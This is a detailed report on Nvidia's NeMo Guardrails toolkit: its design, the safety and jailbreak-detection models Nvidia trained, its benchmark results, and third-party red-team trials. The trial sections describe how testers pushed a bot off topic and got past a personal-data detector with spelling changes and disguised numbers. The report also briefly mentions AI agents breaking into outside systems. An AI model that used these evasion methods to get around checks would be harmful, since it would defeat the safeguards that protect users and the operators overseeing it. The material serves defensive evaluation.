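# Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails: origins, team and outside assessment

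## What the toolkit is, who built it and how it works

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit from Nvidia for controlling applications that run on a large language model. A developer building a customer-service bot, for example, writes rules for the conversation, and the toolkit sits between the user and the model and applies them. Nvidia released it in April 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including in commercial products.

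The toolkit addresses the problem that an LLM will respond to almost anything. Customers using a bank's LLM chatbot can ask about their overdrafts, but they can also ask about an election and will usually get a reply. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) add in *NeMo Guardrails*, the paper that describes the toolkit, that LLMs often state things that are wrong or made up, and that hostile users can write messages, usually called jailbreaks, that draw harmful output from a model.

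### Rules inside the model and rules outside it

A guardrail, or rail, is any rule or check that limits what an LLM application accepts or says. When the paper appeared, most methods added rails through training. The company that makes the model collects a large number of prompts and responses, has people label them (as harmful or harmless, say), and trains the model until it declines certain requests without further instruction. Rebedea and colleagues call the results embedded rails. They object that each new rail usually takes another large set of labelled responses, and that the people who use the model cannot easily change a rail after training. For example, a bank cannot retrain ChatGPT to keep its bot out of politics.

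A programmable rail is a rule that the developer writes and that software outside the model applies while the application runs. The developer can read it, edit it and keep it when switching to another LLM. Developers can get a similar effect more easily by adding an instruction to the prompt, such as telling the model not to discuss politics, and in 2023 this was the most common way they added their own rails. The toolkit adds a program, the Guardrails runtime, that tracks the state of the conversation and uses the developer's rules to choose the next step.

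Although the rules sit outside the model, the runtime still relies on an LLM for much of the work of applying them. The LLM works out what the user means, writes the reply and, in the 2023 safety checks, decides whether a message is acceptable. Rebedea and colleagues concede that the approach "is not a perfect solution" and advise developers not to use the toolkit on its own where they can avoid it, especially for safety. They recommend adding programmable rails on top of embedded ones. They also describe the example applications that come with the toolkit as demonstrations, which developers should strengthen before relying on them.

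### The authors and the older software behind the idea

Traian Rebedea and Razvan Dinu are the paper's equal first authors. Their co-authors are Makesh Narsimhan Sreedhar, Christopher Parisien and Jonathan Cohen, who was Nvidia's vice-president of applied research in 2023. All five worked at Nvidia, though the paper doesn't give their job titles. They presented it in December 2023, eight months after the toolkit's release, at EMNLP, a large annual conference on language processing, held that year in Singapore. The paper was in the system demonstrations track, where researchers show working software. They call their measurements "initial results".

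The toolkit's central device is the canonical form, a short phrase in ordinary English for what a message means, such as "ask about headline numbers". Rebedea and colleagues trace it to a 2022 workshop paper by two of the five, Sreedhar and Parisien, *Prompt Learning for Domain Adaptation in Task-Oriented Dialogue*.

Canonical forms are a looser version of intents, the labels that chatbot developers had used for years to classify messages. Before LLMs, companies built chatbots with software such as Rasa, Google's DialogFlow or Microsoft's LUIS. One component matched each message to an intent from a fixed list, such as "check balance" or "report lost card", and pulled out details such as dates. A dialogue manager then looked up the next step and chose a reply, also from a fixed list. Such a bot says only what its designers wrote, which suits banks. But the designers have to add labels, paths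 and replies for every new topic, and the bot can't help a customer who asks for something that isn't on the list.

A canonical form serves the same purpose as an intent but doesn't have to come from a fixed list. The developer supplies example messages with their canonical forms, and the LLM imitates them but can produce a new phrase for a message that resembles none of the examples. NeMo Guardrails keeps the dialogue manager from the older software and uses the LLM to read messages and write replies.

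Developers write the guardrails in Colang, a language Nvidia designed as a mix of English and Python. Its main unit is the flow, a sequence of messages and actions that the conversation should follow, with branches where necessary. Colang treats everything that happens in the conversation as an event, including typed messages, clicks, gestures and silences, so developers can write rules for users who stop responding as well as for those who ask inappropriate questions.

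### How the runtime handles a message

Rebedea and colleagues print a full prompt for a bot that answers questions about the US jobs report, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes every month. In that prompt, the bot has to answer "how many unemployed people were there in March?" Another user might ask the same bot which party's policies would do more to bring unemployment down. That second question is not in the paper, but the rule the paper gives for politics in a separate illustration would suit the jobs bot just as well.

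The runtime first searches the developer's examples for similar messages. It keeps these examples in a vector database, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For the March question, it fetches the five nearest examples. One is "What is this month's unemployment rate?", with the canonical form "ask about headline numbers". Another is a question about the long-term unemployed, with the canonical form "ask about household survey data".

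Next the runtime assembles a prompt containing a general description of the bot, a short sample conversation in Colang, the five examples with their canonical forms, and the current conversation up to the new question. The LLM continues the pattern by writing a canonical form for that question. The runtime makes this call at a temperature of zero, which removes nearly all randomness from the LLM's choice of words. For the question about March, either of the two phrases above would be defensible. (The bureau takes both the unemployment rate and the number of unemployed people from its household survey, so the labels reflect how the developer divided up the report.) If the developer has supplied examples under a phrase like "ask about politics", the LLM should write that phrase for the political question.

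Once the runtime has a canonical form, it looks for a matching flow. If it finds one, the dialogue manager takes the next step from that flow. For example, a flow for questions about the report leads to a step in which the bot answers from the report, while a flow for politics leads to the step "bot inform cannot answer".

If no flow matches, the runtime prompts the LLM to propose the next step. Rebedea and colleagues give the example of a travel bot whose developer wrote a flow for booking bus tickets. When a user wants a flight, the LLM should generate a similar flow for flights. This is an advantage over the older software, but it is less reassuring for a jobs bot whose developer wrote no flow for politics, because the response to a question about an election then depends on whatever step the LLM proposes.

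Finally, the runtime prompts the LLM to write the message for the chosen step, using a higher temperature (0.7 or 1) so that the wording can vary. One user gets a number for March, and the other gets a polite refusal.

Most of this depends on the LLM assigning the right canonical form to each message. A question such as "Whose fault was the rise in unemployment in March?" falls between the two topics, and the nearest examples could easily be the ones about unemployment figures. If the LLM then labels the message as a question about headline numbers, the flow for politics never starts. More examples make this error less likely, and Rebedea and colleagues found that a developer needs at least three per canonical form for good performance. They also found that some models, including OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, vary the wording of their canonical forms so much that exact matching is unreliable. Their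 solution is to accept a phrase that is close enough in meaning to one the developer defined. The developer then has to set the threshold for similarity. A strict threshold misses political questions in unusual wording, while a loose one leads the system to refuse legitimate questions about the report.

The procedure is also slow. Each prompt depends on the result of the one before, so the runtime cannot send them all at once. The authors estimated that the cost and delay were about three times those of an ordinary LLM call. They suggested that a single call might sometimes replace all three, and that smaller, cheaper models could do some of the work.

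### Execution rails and the yes/no check

The rules described so far, which keep a conversation on permitted subjects or on a set path, are called topical rails. An execution rail runs code to check a message or do nearly any other job. The developer writes a function in Python, calls it from a flow, and uses the result to decide what happens next. One sample application passes questions about mathematics and distances to the calculation service WolframAlpha and has the LLM phrase the result.

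The safety rails in the 2023 paper are all much simpler than this flexibility suggests. For each one, the code pastes a piece of text into a short prompt that an LLM answers with yes or no.

An input rail does this with the user's message before the dialogue steps begin, using a prompt to check whether the instruction would make a language model break moderation policies or give answers that it ideally should not. An output rail does the same with the finished reply, checking whether it is legal, ethical and harmless. If a message fails either check, the bot tells the user that the message breaks the moderation policy. The March question would pass both checks, and the question about the parties most likely would too, since asking it is neither illegal nor harmful. Only the topical rail stops the second question, so a developer who switches on the safety checks but writes no flows still has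 a bot that talks about politics.

Fact-checking probably matters more than moderation for the jobs bot. The fact-checking rail assumes that the application has retrieved a relevant passage, here from the jobs report. It gives the LLM that passage as evidence and the bot's reply as a hypothesis, and asks whether the evidence supports the hypothesis. Rebedea and colleagues include a flow for this case. If the bot gives a figure for March that the report does not support, and the LLM answers no, the flow removes the reply and the bot tells the user that it does not know.

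The toolkit includes a hallucination rail for cases where there is no document to check an answer against. Its method comes from an earlier system, SelfCheckGPT. The runtime has the LLM answer the same question several times at a high temperature, then asks it whether one of the answers agrees with the rest. The method assumes that an LLM will repeat facts it has learned, while invented details will vary between attempts, so the check misses a falsehood that the model repeats every time. In the NeMo Guardrails paper's sample flow for questions about people, the bot keeps a reply that fails the check but adds a warning that it may be wrong.

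When one LLM prompt checks the work of another, the checking prompt contains the suspect message, so wording that misleads the model in conversation may also mislead it in the check. However, checking is a much narrower task than holding a conversation, and the developer can give it to a different, stronger model. Rebedea and colleagues specify "a powerful, well-aligned LLM" for the purpose, and in their own small test the input and output rails together stopped nearly all the harmful prompts. The quality of the check therefore depends heavily on which model does it.

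How well a check works also depends on the surrounding code. The output check printed in the 2023 paper searched the LLM's answer for the letters "no" and let the bot's message through if it did not find them, so an answer that was neither yes nor no could count as approval. The authors already planned to supplement these prompts with purpose-built models, and Nvidia has since trained several.

Each of these checks makes another LLM call. A jobs bot with an input rail, an output rail and a fact-checking rail makes three calls on top of those that produce the reply. The hallucination rail needs several more because it collects extra answers.

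### Versions since 2023

The toolkit's main example, the jobs-report prompt, was written for OpenAI's text-davinci-003. According to Nvidia's *Releases* page, version 0.6.0 was the first beta, and the small update that followed it replaced text-davinci-003, by then deprecated, with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in every configuration and example. Programmable rails are meant for this situation, since developers can keep their rules when the model changes. Changing models still takes some work, because the toolkit uses different prompts for different LLMs.

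Nvidia has also produced a second version of Colang, and configurations written for the first must be converted to work with it. In version 0.10.0 of the toolkit, Nvidia added a tool that does a significant part of the conversion and extended the standard library to Colang 2. The new version has not replaced the old one, and Nvidia was still fixing the beginners' tutorial for Colang 1.0 in 2026.

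Much of the other recent work has gone into checking messages, and less of it into steering conversations:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 0.10.0 | A module for connecting content-safety models |
| 0.18.0 | A memory of earlier safety-model results, to save time and money on repeated calls |
| 0.20.0 | Support for multilingual safety models, with refusals in the user's language |
| 0.22.0 | Streaming and monitoring for a faster engine that runs input and output rails |

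The entries for 0.18.0 and 0.20.0 come from successive editions of Nvidia's *Release Notes*, which list the company's own Nemotron Safety Guard as one of the multilingual models. The stored results address the old complaint about cost, but only for text the application has already checked.

Version 0.21.0 was current in early spring 2026. GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026), which tracks the project's releases, dates the next version, 0.22.0, to 22 May 2026, and that version was still the newest in mid-June. Its main change reduces the toolkit's reliance on LangChain, a popular library for connecting programs to LLMs that it had depended on since 2023. Many customers had asked Nvidia for this. According to Nvidia's *Release Notes*, the toolkit now has its own client for any service that follows OpenAI's interface, and developers who use certain other providers, including Anthropic,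 can still choose LangChain. Most existing configurations work unchanged, but some need rewriting. The notes also document anonymous usage reporting, which developers can turn off.

Nvidia maintains the project and keeps the code on GitHub under NVIDIA-NeMo, with its other NeMo software. It also offers a microservice, a packaged version that runs as a service other programs can call, which is free to developers for research, development and testing. *NeMo Guardrails* (April 2026), an unofficial wiki page, describes the library as the option for development and the microservice as the option for production. Both accept the same configuration files, so a developer can write the rules for a jobs bot on a laptop and later move them to a company's servers.

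### The agent-safety platform of September 2026

On 28 September 2026 Nvidia announced a separate product, the Open Agent Safety Platform, for AI agents, which are LLM applications that carry out tasks on computers as well as talk. It followed several cases of agents breaking into outside systems, including one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Justin Boitano, Nvidia's vice-president of enterprise AI, said the platform could have stopped that breach, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026).

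The platform's two parts are OpenShell and Sentry, not NeMo Guardrails. Nvidia (2026) describes OpenShell as open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox, sealed off from the rest of the computer, and Sentry as a system that monitors the agent's traffic from a separate chip. Tilo (2026), in *Nvidia unveils platform to prevent AI agents from going rogue*, quotes chief executive Jensen Huang describing the platform as "bringing together OpenShell and Sentry". Neither news story mentions NeMo Guardrails.

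The two products also differ in what they control. NeMo Guardrails deals mainly with the messages between a user and a model, and its topical rails and yes/no checks depend on an LLM to interpret the text. OpenShell controls what an agent can reach. It denies access by default, grants only the permissions that the task needs, and enforces them where, in Nvidia's words, enforcement "cannot be influenced by model output". These controls are useful for an agent that can log in to a company's payroll system, but they add little to a jobs bot that only answers questions.

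At least one article on the September announcement, *Nvidia* (2026) by the German IT firm ctsd, mistook NeMo Guardrails for the framework that Nvidia had just released. The toolkit was more than three years old by then. *Deploy NeMo Guardrails on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Geada, 2026), published on 9 September, almost three weeks before the announcement, gives instructions for running it on the software company Red Hat's platform. ctsd's main criticism is sounder than its chronology. The firm argues that prompt-level guardrails are a heuristic that a sufficiently hostile input can get around, and that anyone who gives an agent access to real systems needs to restrict its permissions in the underlying infrastructure.

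## Nvidia's safety models and its own test results

The 2023 paper on NeMo Guardrails includes small tests of each kind of rail. Nvidia ran them on OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo and a few small open models, all long since superseded, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They also help explain why Nvidia later trained its own safety models.

### The 2023 tests

To test the moderation rails, Rebedea and colleagues took 100 harmful prompts and 100 helpful ones from two collections published by the AI company Anthropic. People had rated the harmful prompts from 0 to 4 for how well they drew inappropriate replies from language models, and the team sampled only from those rated 4. They counted a prompt as blocked if the user got no answer, whether a rail stopped it or the model declined on its own.

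| Model and rails | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 alone | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 with input rail | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003 with both rails | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo alone | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo with both rails | about 99% | 2% |

The rails made an enormous difference to text-davinci-003, which answered three-quarters of the harmful prompts when left alone. For gpt-3.5-turbo they stopped about six more harmful prompts in 100 and cost two helpful ones. So the rails add least where the model is already well aligned, and there the false alarms start to matter. Suppose a bot built on gpt-3.5-turbo receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. At these rates the rails would stop about six harmful messages that the model would have answered, and would refuse nearly 200 legitimate ones. (The rates themselves rest on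 a handful of prompts, so this is only a rough guide.)

The topical test used 231 customer queries to a bank, three for each of 77 intents. It measured how often the LLM gave a query the right canonical form and how often the runtime then chose the right next step. With all the available examples loaded, text-davinci-003 got the canonical form right 77% of the time and the next step 83% of the time. With one example per intent, those figures fell to 50% and 63%.

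The gpt-3.5-turbo model, which did so well on moderation, did badly here. Only 38% of its canonical forms matched exactly, because it kept rewording them, although accepting near matches raised its score to 73%. With near matches accepted, the much smaller open model falcon-7b-instruct scored 76%. The best result for the next step was 84%, so about one query in six still got the wrong one. Since every query was about banking, the test doesn't measure how often the bot would refuse a question about something else.

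To test fact-checking, the team took passages, questions and answers from MS MARCO, a public collection, and had text-davinci-003 rewrite correct answers into plausible ones that the passage did not support. The test used equal numbers of supported and unsupported answers, so guessing would score 50%. Both OpenAI models, gpt-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003, scored about 80%. gpt-3.5-turbo was better at spotting unsupported answers, and text-davinci-003 was better at accepting supported ones.

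The hallucination test had only 20 questions, all with a false premise, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. text-davinci-003 answered all of them as if the premise were true, and the rail caught 70% of those answers. In the main text, gpt-3.5-turbo goes from handling 65% of the questions properly to 95% with the rail, a gain of 30 points. The appendix puts the improvement at 25%, a difference of one question. The test included no ordinary questions, so it doesn't measure how often the rail would cast doubt on a correct answer.

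### Why Nvidia trained its own models

Rebedea and colleagues had already conceded that the toolkit was slow and that developers needed other safeguards as well. Speed was one reason to train purpose-built models. Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice-president, told reporters in January 2025 that people had been using larger LLMs as guardrails and that customers worried about the delay, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. A small model trained for one job can run faster and cost less. It can also identify the category of harm, whereas the 2023 checks returned only yes or no. The category is useful because an application usually needs to tell the user why it blocked a request.

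Nvidia also wanted something it could sell, but many of the best public datasets for training safety models contain text written by OpenAI's models, whose terms restrict commercial use. Nvidia therefore had to build its own dataset.

### Content safety

In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) first listed 13 main categories of content to catch, such as violence, threats and breaches of privacy, and nine rarer ones, such as fraud and malware. They took prompts from an Anthropic collection, had the open model Mistral answer them, and gave the results to 12 annotators. At least three annotators labelled each exchange, and they agreed about 74% of the time. The team's dataset had reached 26,541 exchanges when the paper appeared, and the team used 11,000 for its experiments.

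Annotators could mark unclear cases "Needs Caution". The team then trained two versions of Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta. The defensive version treats those cases as unsafe, and the permissive version treats them as safe.

Nvidia reports most of its results as F1 scores. F1 combines recall, the share of harmful inputs that a check catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either part is low. On Nvidia's own test data, the original Llama Guard scored 0.62, and the permissive and defensive versions Nvidia trained from it scored 0.76 and 0.85. On OpenAI's moderation data, the original scored 0.76, the permissive version 0.77 and the defensive version only 0.68. Part of the gain on Nvidia's data comes from closer agreement with Nvidia's idea of what counts as unsafe.

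The paper also proposes running several safety models together, with an algorithm that learns which to rely on. The algorithm comes with a limit on its regret, which is its total penalty for errors minus that of the best single model in hindsight. With K models and T decisions, expected regret grows no faster than the square root of T log K, so the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero. But the algorithm needs to know which of its decisions were wrong, and few chatbots supply that information automatically. The example configuration that Nvidia later published for the toolkit uses one content-safety model.

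*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) enlarged the dataset to 34,248 samples and fixed a problem with the labels. Annotators had judged each exchange as a whole, so a request for help with a crime made the exchange count as unsafe even if the model refused. A safety model trained on such labels would learn to block refusals. The team therefore had three LLMs vote on whether the response itself was harmful. With the old labels, F1 for judging responses fell from 0.75 to 0.51 on one benchmark and from 0.79 to 0.52 on another.

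Nvidia advertises the dataset as "over 35,000 human-annotated data samples", but it contains 34,248, and 5,200 of those are refusals that an LLM was prompted to write. LLM votes also decided many of the labels on responses.

The resulting model is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with light additional training. It averaged 0.808 across four benchmark scores, a little below the 0.828 of WildGuard, an open model whose training data came mostly from GPT-4. The printed average for Llama Guard 3, which Meta built on the same base, is 0.764, but the four scores beside it average 0.790, so Nvidia's lead is closer to two points than four. Nvidia's model offers companies performance near WildGuard's without the licensing problem.

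Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the data is mainly in English, that one model wrote nearly all the responses apart from the added refusals, and that some important categories, including threats and sexual content involving minors, have too few examples. All 12 annotators lived in the United States. Ghosh and colleagues also think that further training could make the model more resistant to jailbreaks and less likely to block harmless messages.

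### Topic control

Three of the toolkit's five authors also worked on the topic-control data. For *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) had LLMs write 1,080 conversations in nine domains, including banking, travel and health. Each conversation comes with detailed instructions for the bot. The LLMs then wrote distractors, which are messages meant to lead the bot away from its task. In a conversation about booking a flight, for instance, the user asks how to get a pilot's licence. The researchers trained models to answer the relevant messages and decline the distractors.

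Developers write the rules in ordinary English instead of Colang. For the jobs-report bot, they could write a paragraph about what the bot may discuss and have the model apply it, without collecting example messages for "ask about politics".

The researchers tested the models on banking conversations, which they had kept out of the training data. GPT-4-turbo scored an F1 of 0.815 on distractors written by GPT-4, but only 0.675 on distractors that two human experts wrote for 20 of the conversations. It caught just over half of the human-written distractors. People change the subject more subtly than LLMs do. For example, after discussing a flight to Miami, a person might ask about the best beaches nearby, while an LLM might ask for a book recommendation. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model caught only 16% of the human-written distractors before training on the dataset. After training,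 it caught 81%, with an F1 of 0.885, and still answered nearly all the legitimate questions.

That is a large improvement from a small dataset, though the model still fails on about one distractor in five. Sreedhar and colleagues note that the human test was small and confined to banking. They also found that nearly all the models became easier to distract as conversations got longer. A question like "Whose fault was the rise in unemployment in March?" is closer to the human distractors than to the synthetic ones, so the lower scores on the human distractors better indicate how a jobs bot would perform.

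When Nvidia added this data to the Aegis 2.0 training mix, the model also got better at applying safety categories it had not seen in training. Its F1 score rose from 0.895 to 0.941 for medical advice, for example, and from 0.722 to 0.748 for financial advice. Judging whether a message breaks a written rule seems to take much the same skill whether the rule concerns safety or another subject, such as flight bookings.

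### Jailbreak detection

The jailbreak detector is much simpler and doesn't use an LLM to judge the prompt. Galinkin and Sablotny (2024), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, use an existing model from the data company Snowflake to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. A random forest then classifies the prompt as a jailbreak or not by combining the results of 100 decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data.

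The training and validation data contained 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks and 15,505 were harmless examples. VentureBeat reported "17,000 known successful jailbreaks", which is more than ten times the actual number.

| Test data | F1 | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's own test set | 0.83 | 22% | 0.9% |
| JailbreakHub | 0.96 | 4% | 0.4% |
| ToxicChat | 0.28 | 81% | 0.2% |

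The detector's main strength is its low rate of false alarms. On JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and similar sites, Meta's PromptGuard wrongly blocked about half of the harmless prompts, and gpt-3.5-turbo, prompted to check them, blocked 72%. Those rates would make either one nearly unusable for a company.

It is harder to tell how many jailbreaks the detector misses. Galinkin and Sablotny regard JailbreakHub as the most realistic of the three tests, but most of their training data came from a collection of jailbreaks by the same research group, so the detector may have done well partly because the material was familiar. ToxicChat consists of ordinary chatbot conversations with a few jailbreaks among them, and the detector missed four out of five of those jailbreaks. Galinkin and Sablotny believe that some of ToxicChat's labels are wrong, but they count only slightly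 fewer jailbreaks than the labels do, too small a difference to explain so many misses. PromptGuard scored 0.53 on the same data, nearly twice the detector's score.

### The three microservices

In January 2025 Nvidia released three microservices under its NIM brand, for content safety, topic control and jailbreak detection. A commercial licence then cost $4,500 a year per graphics processor, though developers could try the microservices for free.

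Developers can connect the safety models to the toolkit by naming them and listing the checks to run in a few lines of a configuration file, without writing any dialogue flows. In Nvidia's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*, all three models check the user's message, and the content-safety model also checks the reply.

Nvidia tested the combination on a bot that answers questions from company documents, using 215 of its own interactions and an LLM as judge. The bot ran on Llama 3.1 70B and had written instructions about how to behave in every case.

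| Guardrails | Policy violations detected | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.91 seconds |
| Content safety | 83.0% | 1.29 seconds |
| Content safety and jailbreak detection | 89.1% | 1.36 seconds |
| All three | 98.9% | 1.44 seconds |

The models cut the share of undetected violations from 25% to about 1% and added roughly half a second of delay, which is a worthwhile trade if the figures hold up elsewhere. Most of the delay comes from the content-safety checks, the first layer. Nvidia writes that this layer also brought the greatest gain in compliance, but in its own table topic control added more (9.8 points against 8), even though it came last, when the fewest violations remained.

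Total delay rose by about 58%, a smaller increase than in 2023, when the original procedure tripled it. The tests are not equivalent, because the newer one left out the three-step runtime that caused most of the earlier delay.

Nvidia has been less careful with the numbers in its marketing. At the January 2025 briefing, the company promised 50% better protection. Its product page gives both a 1.4-fold and a 1.5-fold improvement in compliance, apparently for the same benchmark of five guardrails, while the published table for three guardrails works out to about 1.3-fold. None of these figures measures how many legitimate requests the guardrails refused, which matters because a bot that refused everything would detect every violation.

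### Nemotron models in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia now releases its safety models under the Nemotron name. Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 keeps the Llama 3.1 base and extends content safety to nine languages and 23 categories. Nvidia trained it on synthetic data from a process called CultureGuard.

The company then moved to a smaller base model, Google's Gemma 3 with four billion parameters. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B* (2026) describes the resulting model, first released in November 2025. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, generated explanations of why each label in the Aegis 2.0 and CantTalkAboutThis data was correct, and Nvidia trained the smaller model on them. Developers can give the smaller model a custom policy and choose whether it reasons before answering. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* recommends the slower reasoning mode for complex or unfamiliar policies.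 Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* (2026), released in March, added support for images.

Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (June 2026) combines the two. The model accepts text and an image, supports 12 languages, and can apply a developer's own policy. Nvidia gives the example of a user who asks which supplements might lower their cholesterol. The default policy would classify this as unsafe, but a policy that permits general health advice would allow it.

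On English text, the new model performs about as well as the Aegis 2.0 model from January 2025, with half the parameters. Its F1 on the Aegis 2.0 test is 0.86 for prompts and 0.85 for responses, while the older model scored 0.87 on both. The new model's improvements are in its handling of other languages, images and custom policies.

The model's results on those newer abilities are uneven. Its F1 score is 0.95 on one multilingual benchmark and 0.72 on another. On MM-SafetyBench, which tests harmful requests that come with images, it got 55% right. Reasoning doesn't reliably help with custom policies. It raised the score for a game developer's policy from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered the score for a film producer's policy from 0.86 to 0.73.

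Nvidia reports false alarm rates of between 0.1% and 6% for this model on three collections of harmless images and questions. These collections contain exam problems, documents and diagrams, which few safety models should have much trouble recognising as harmless. Harmless messages that sound dangerous are a harder test. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes such messages, the model classified 85% of prompts correctly.

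### Testing before deployment

Nvidia tells developers to test the models on data from their own application, and the toolkit includes a program for doing so. The developer writes down the bot's policies, collects sample conversations with the expected outcome of each, and has an LLM judge the results. Nvidia advises running the judge several times and having people check a sample for every policy, as well as any case where its verdicts differ between runs.

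For a jobs bot, testing with a few hundred well-chosen messages would probably be more informative than all the benchmarks above. The results could show whether topic control blocks questions about the election while allowing awkward but legitimate ones about unemployment, and whether a particular check catches enough to justify the delay it adds. The test set needs plenty of harmless messages to reveal false alarms.

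Tests like these are much weaker evidence about attacks, because a fixed list contains only attacks that people have already thought of. Nvidia recommends its open-source scanner, Garak, for finding weaknesses. But the jailbreak detector's training data included 126 prompts generated with Garak, so the detector may do well against Garak partly because it was trained on some of the same attacks. Real attackers can also try another message when one fails, and none of the scores above account for this. Galinkin and Sablotny cite earlier research, mostly on image recognition, in which every defence examined failed once attackers adapted to it. They add that only use in production can supply enough data to judge their detector's long-term performance.

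## Hands-on trials and developers' judgements

Robust Intelligence, a San Francisco company that sold AI security software, tested NeMo Guardrails within weeks of its release and described the results in two blog posts, beginning with *NeMo Guardrails Early Look* (2023) on 31 May. The tests used version 0.1.0, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and Nvidia's own example of a bot that answers questions about the US jobs report and declines everything else.

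### The Robust Intelligence trial

The topical rails generally worked on simple questions. However, the testers found it fairly easy to lead the bot gradually away from the jobs report, especially if they began with a subject that the report mentions. They eventually had it discussing such unrelated subjects as a nineteenth-century European war, the *Back to the Future* films, a former US president and a government ministry in Quebec. The toolkit's design probably explains this. The LLM tends to give a legitimate label to a message that resembles the developer's legitimate examples, and it reads the conversation so far, including the bot's answers, when it labels the next message.

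Even after the bot went off topic, Robust Intelligence's testers could only get it to answer factual questions. The company's description of this as "unfettered access to the LLM" overstates what they found.

The bot also behaved very differently after each restart and sometimes kept following an instruction from several messages earlier. By the end of one chat, it answered a legitimate question about the jobs report with a stock "I don't know". The testers could not tell whether the rails or the LLM caused the variation. Some variation is expected because the runtime generates replies at a high temperature, but that doesn't explain why a rail would block a question it was meant to allow. The posts describe selected conversations and give no success rates, so they show that the rails could fail but not how often.

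For the second post, the testers invented a phone company with 50 plans and asked the bot to recommend one. When they supplied the plans as a table, the bot made up the details. They then rewrote the table as sentences and switched on Nvidia's fact-checking rail. The bot answered the first three questions almost flawlessly, but in reply to the fourth it offered a nonexistent "plan 55" with more data and a higher price than any real plan, and the rail did not block the answer.

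According to Robust Intelligence, Nvidia explained that the LLM had trouble verifying so many facts in one query. That is plausible, because Nvidia's own fact-checking test paired each answer with a passage of ordinary text, not a catalogue of 50 similar products. But many companies would want a bot for this kind of catalogue.

Robust Intelligence had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it sold a competing product, AI Firewall, and both posts end by inviting readers to request a demonstration. Even so, the posts are fairer than much of the coverage that followed. The testers called the toolkit "an impressive effort" and thought it was moving in the right direction. They also quoted Nvidia's warning that the examples were not "out-of-the-box safety features".

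### The reported data leak

The trial became widely known through the Financial Times article *Nvidia's AI software tricked into leaking data* (2023). The newspaper reported that the testers needed only hours to get past the restrictions, and that a simple swap of letters led the system to release personal information from a database. The technology site The Decoder repeated the story in a short item, *Researchers claim they hacked Nvidia's NeMo framework*. A legal commentary on JD Supra discussed it alongside a ChatGPT bug that had exposed real users' queries that March.

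The testers gave the bot a made-up table of employees, with a column standing in for social security numbers, so no real person's data leaked in the trial. Nvidia supplied no safeguard for personal data, and the detector the testers defeated was one they had written themselves. They cautioned that, as newcomers to the product, they might not have written it well.

Their first detector only searched the bot's reply for the name of the column. Asking the bot to change the spelling defeated it, and this is apparently the letter swap in the newspaper's account. The second detector looked for numbers in the right format, and the third, modelled on Nvidia's fact-checking rail, used an LLM to check whether the reply contained private numbers. Both missed numbers that the bot gave in disguised or partial form, although in one case the number was also wrong.

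The testers ran this experiment to argue that nobody should build such a system. An attacker can keep disguising requests for the same information in new ways, and a more capable LLM will follow those requests more accurately. Robust Intelligence therefore called guardrails "a poor use of the technology" for this purpose and advised developers to remove personal data before a bot can reach it. It added that the toolkit's authors also discouraged this use of rails.

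Jonathan Cohen, the Nvidia vice-president who co-wrote the 2023 paper, told the Financial Times that the software was a "starting point" for building chatbots and that the trial had identified further steps needed before production use, which was consistent with what Nvidia had already written about its examples. Cohen also said that Nvidia had received no other reports of the product misbehaving, but the lack of reports is hard to interpret because he declined to say how many businesses used it. After the newspaper asked for comment, Nvidia told Robust Intelligence that it had fixed one root cause of the problems, which neither the newspaper nor the company identified. Robust Intelligence advised its clients to avoid the product.

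Nvidia later filled some of the gaps, according to a copy of the toolkit's changelog kept by Safety CLI, a company that scans Python software for vulnerabilities. One release, apparently version 0.6.0, added a ready-made detector for personal data and a second way to check facts, using a purpose-built model called AlignScore. The same release also merged the original examples into a single sample bot and removed the old ones. Anyone repeating the trial today would have to rebuild the jobs-report bot and choose another LLM, so the 2023 results are weak evidence about current versions, though the advice about personal data doesn't depend on the version.

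### Criticisms of the design

Academic critics have focused on the k-nearest neighbours search, which finds the developer's examples closest to each message. Dong, Mu and colleagues argue in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) that the toolkit's effectiveness is "closely tied" to how well this search performs.

Nvidia's 2023 results partly support the criticism of the search for similar examples, since text-davinci-003 labelled banking queries much less accurately when it had fewer examples. But the LLM can ignore the examples the search finds, so poor matches don't always lead to a wrong label. Developers can also replace the model that does the matching. The criticism doesn't apply to input and output checks, which don't use similar examples.

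Dong and colleagues also object that NeMo Guardrails and two other open-source products, Llama Guard and Guardrails AI, provide only "basic infrastructure". Developers get a language for writing rules and a sample workflow, but no thorough study of whether anyone can build a satisfactory guardrail with them. The researchers want developers to specify, test and verify guardrails as engineers do with safety-critical software for cars and aircraft. Nvidia largely concedes the point. On the project's introductory GitHub page, it calls evaluating the safety of LLM applications "still an open research question" and tells developers that the built-in guardrails may not suit their purposes.

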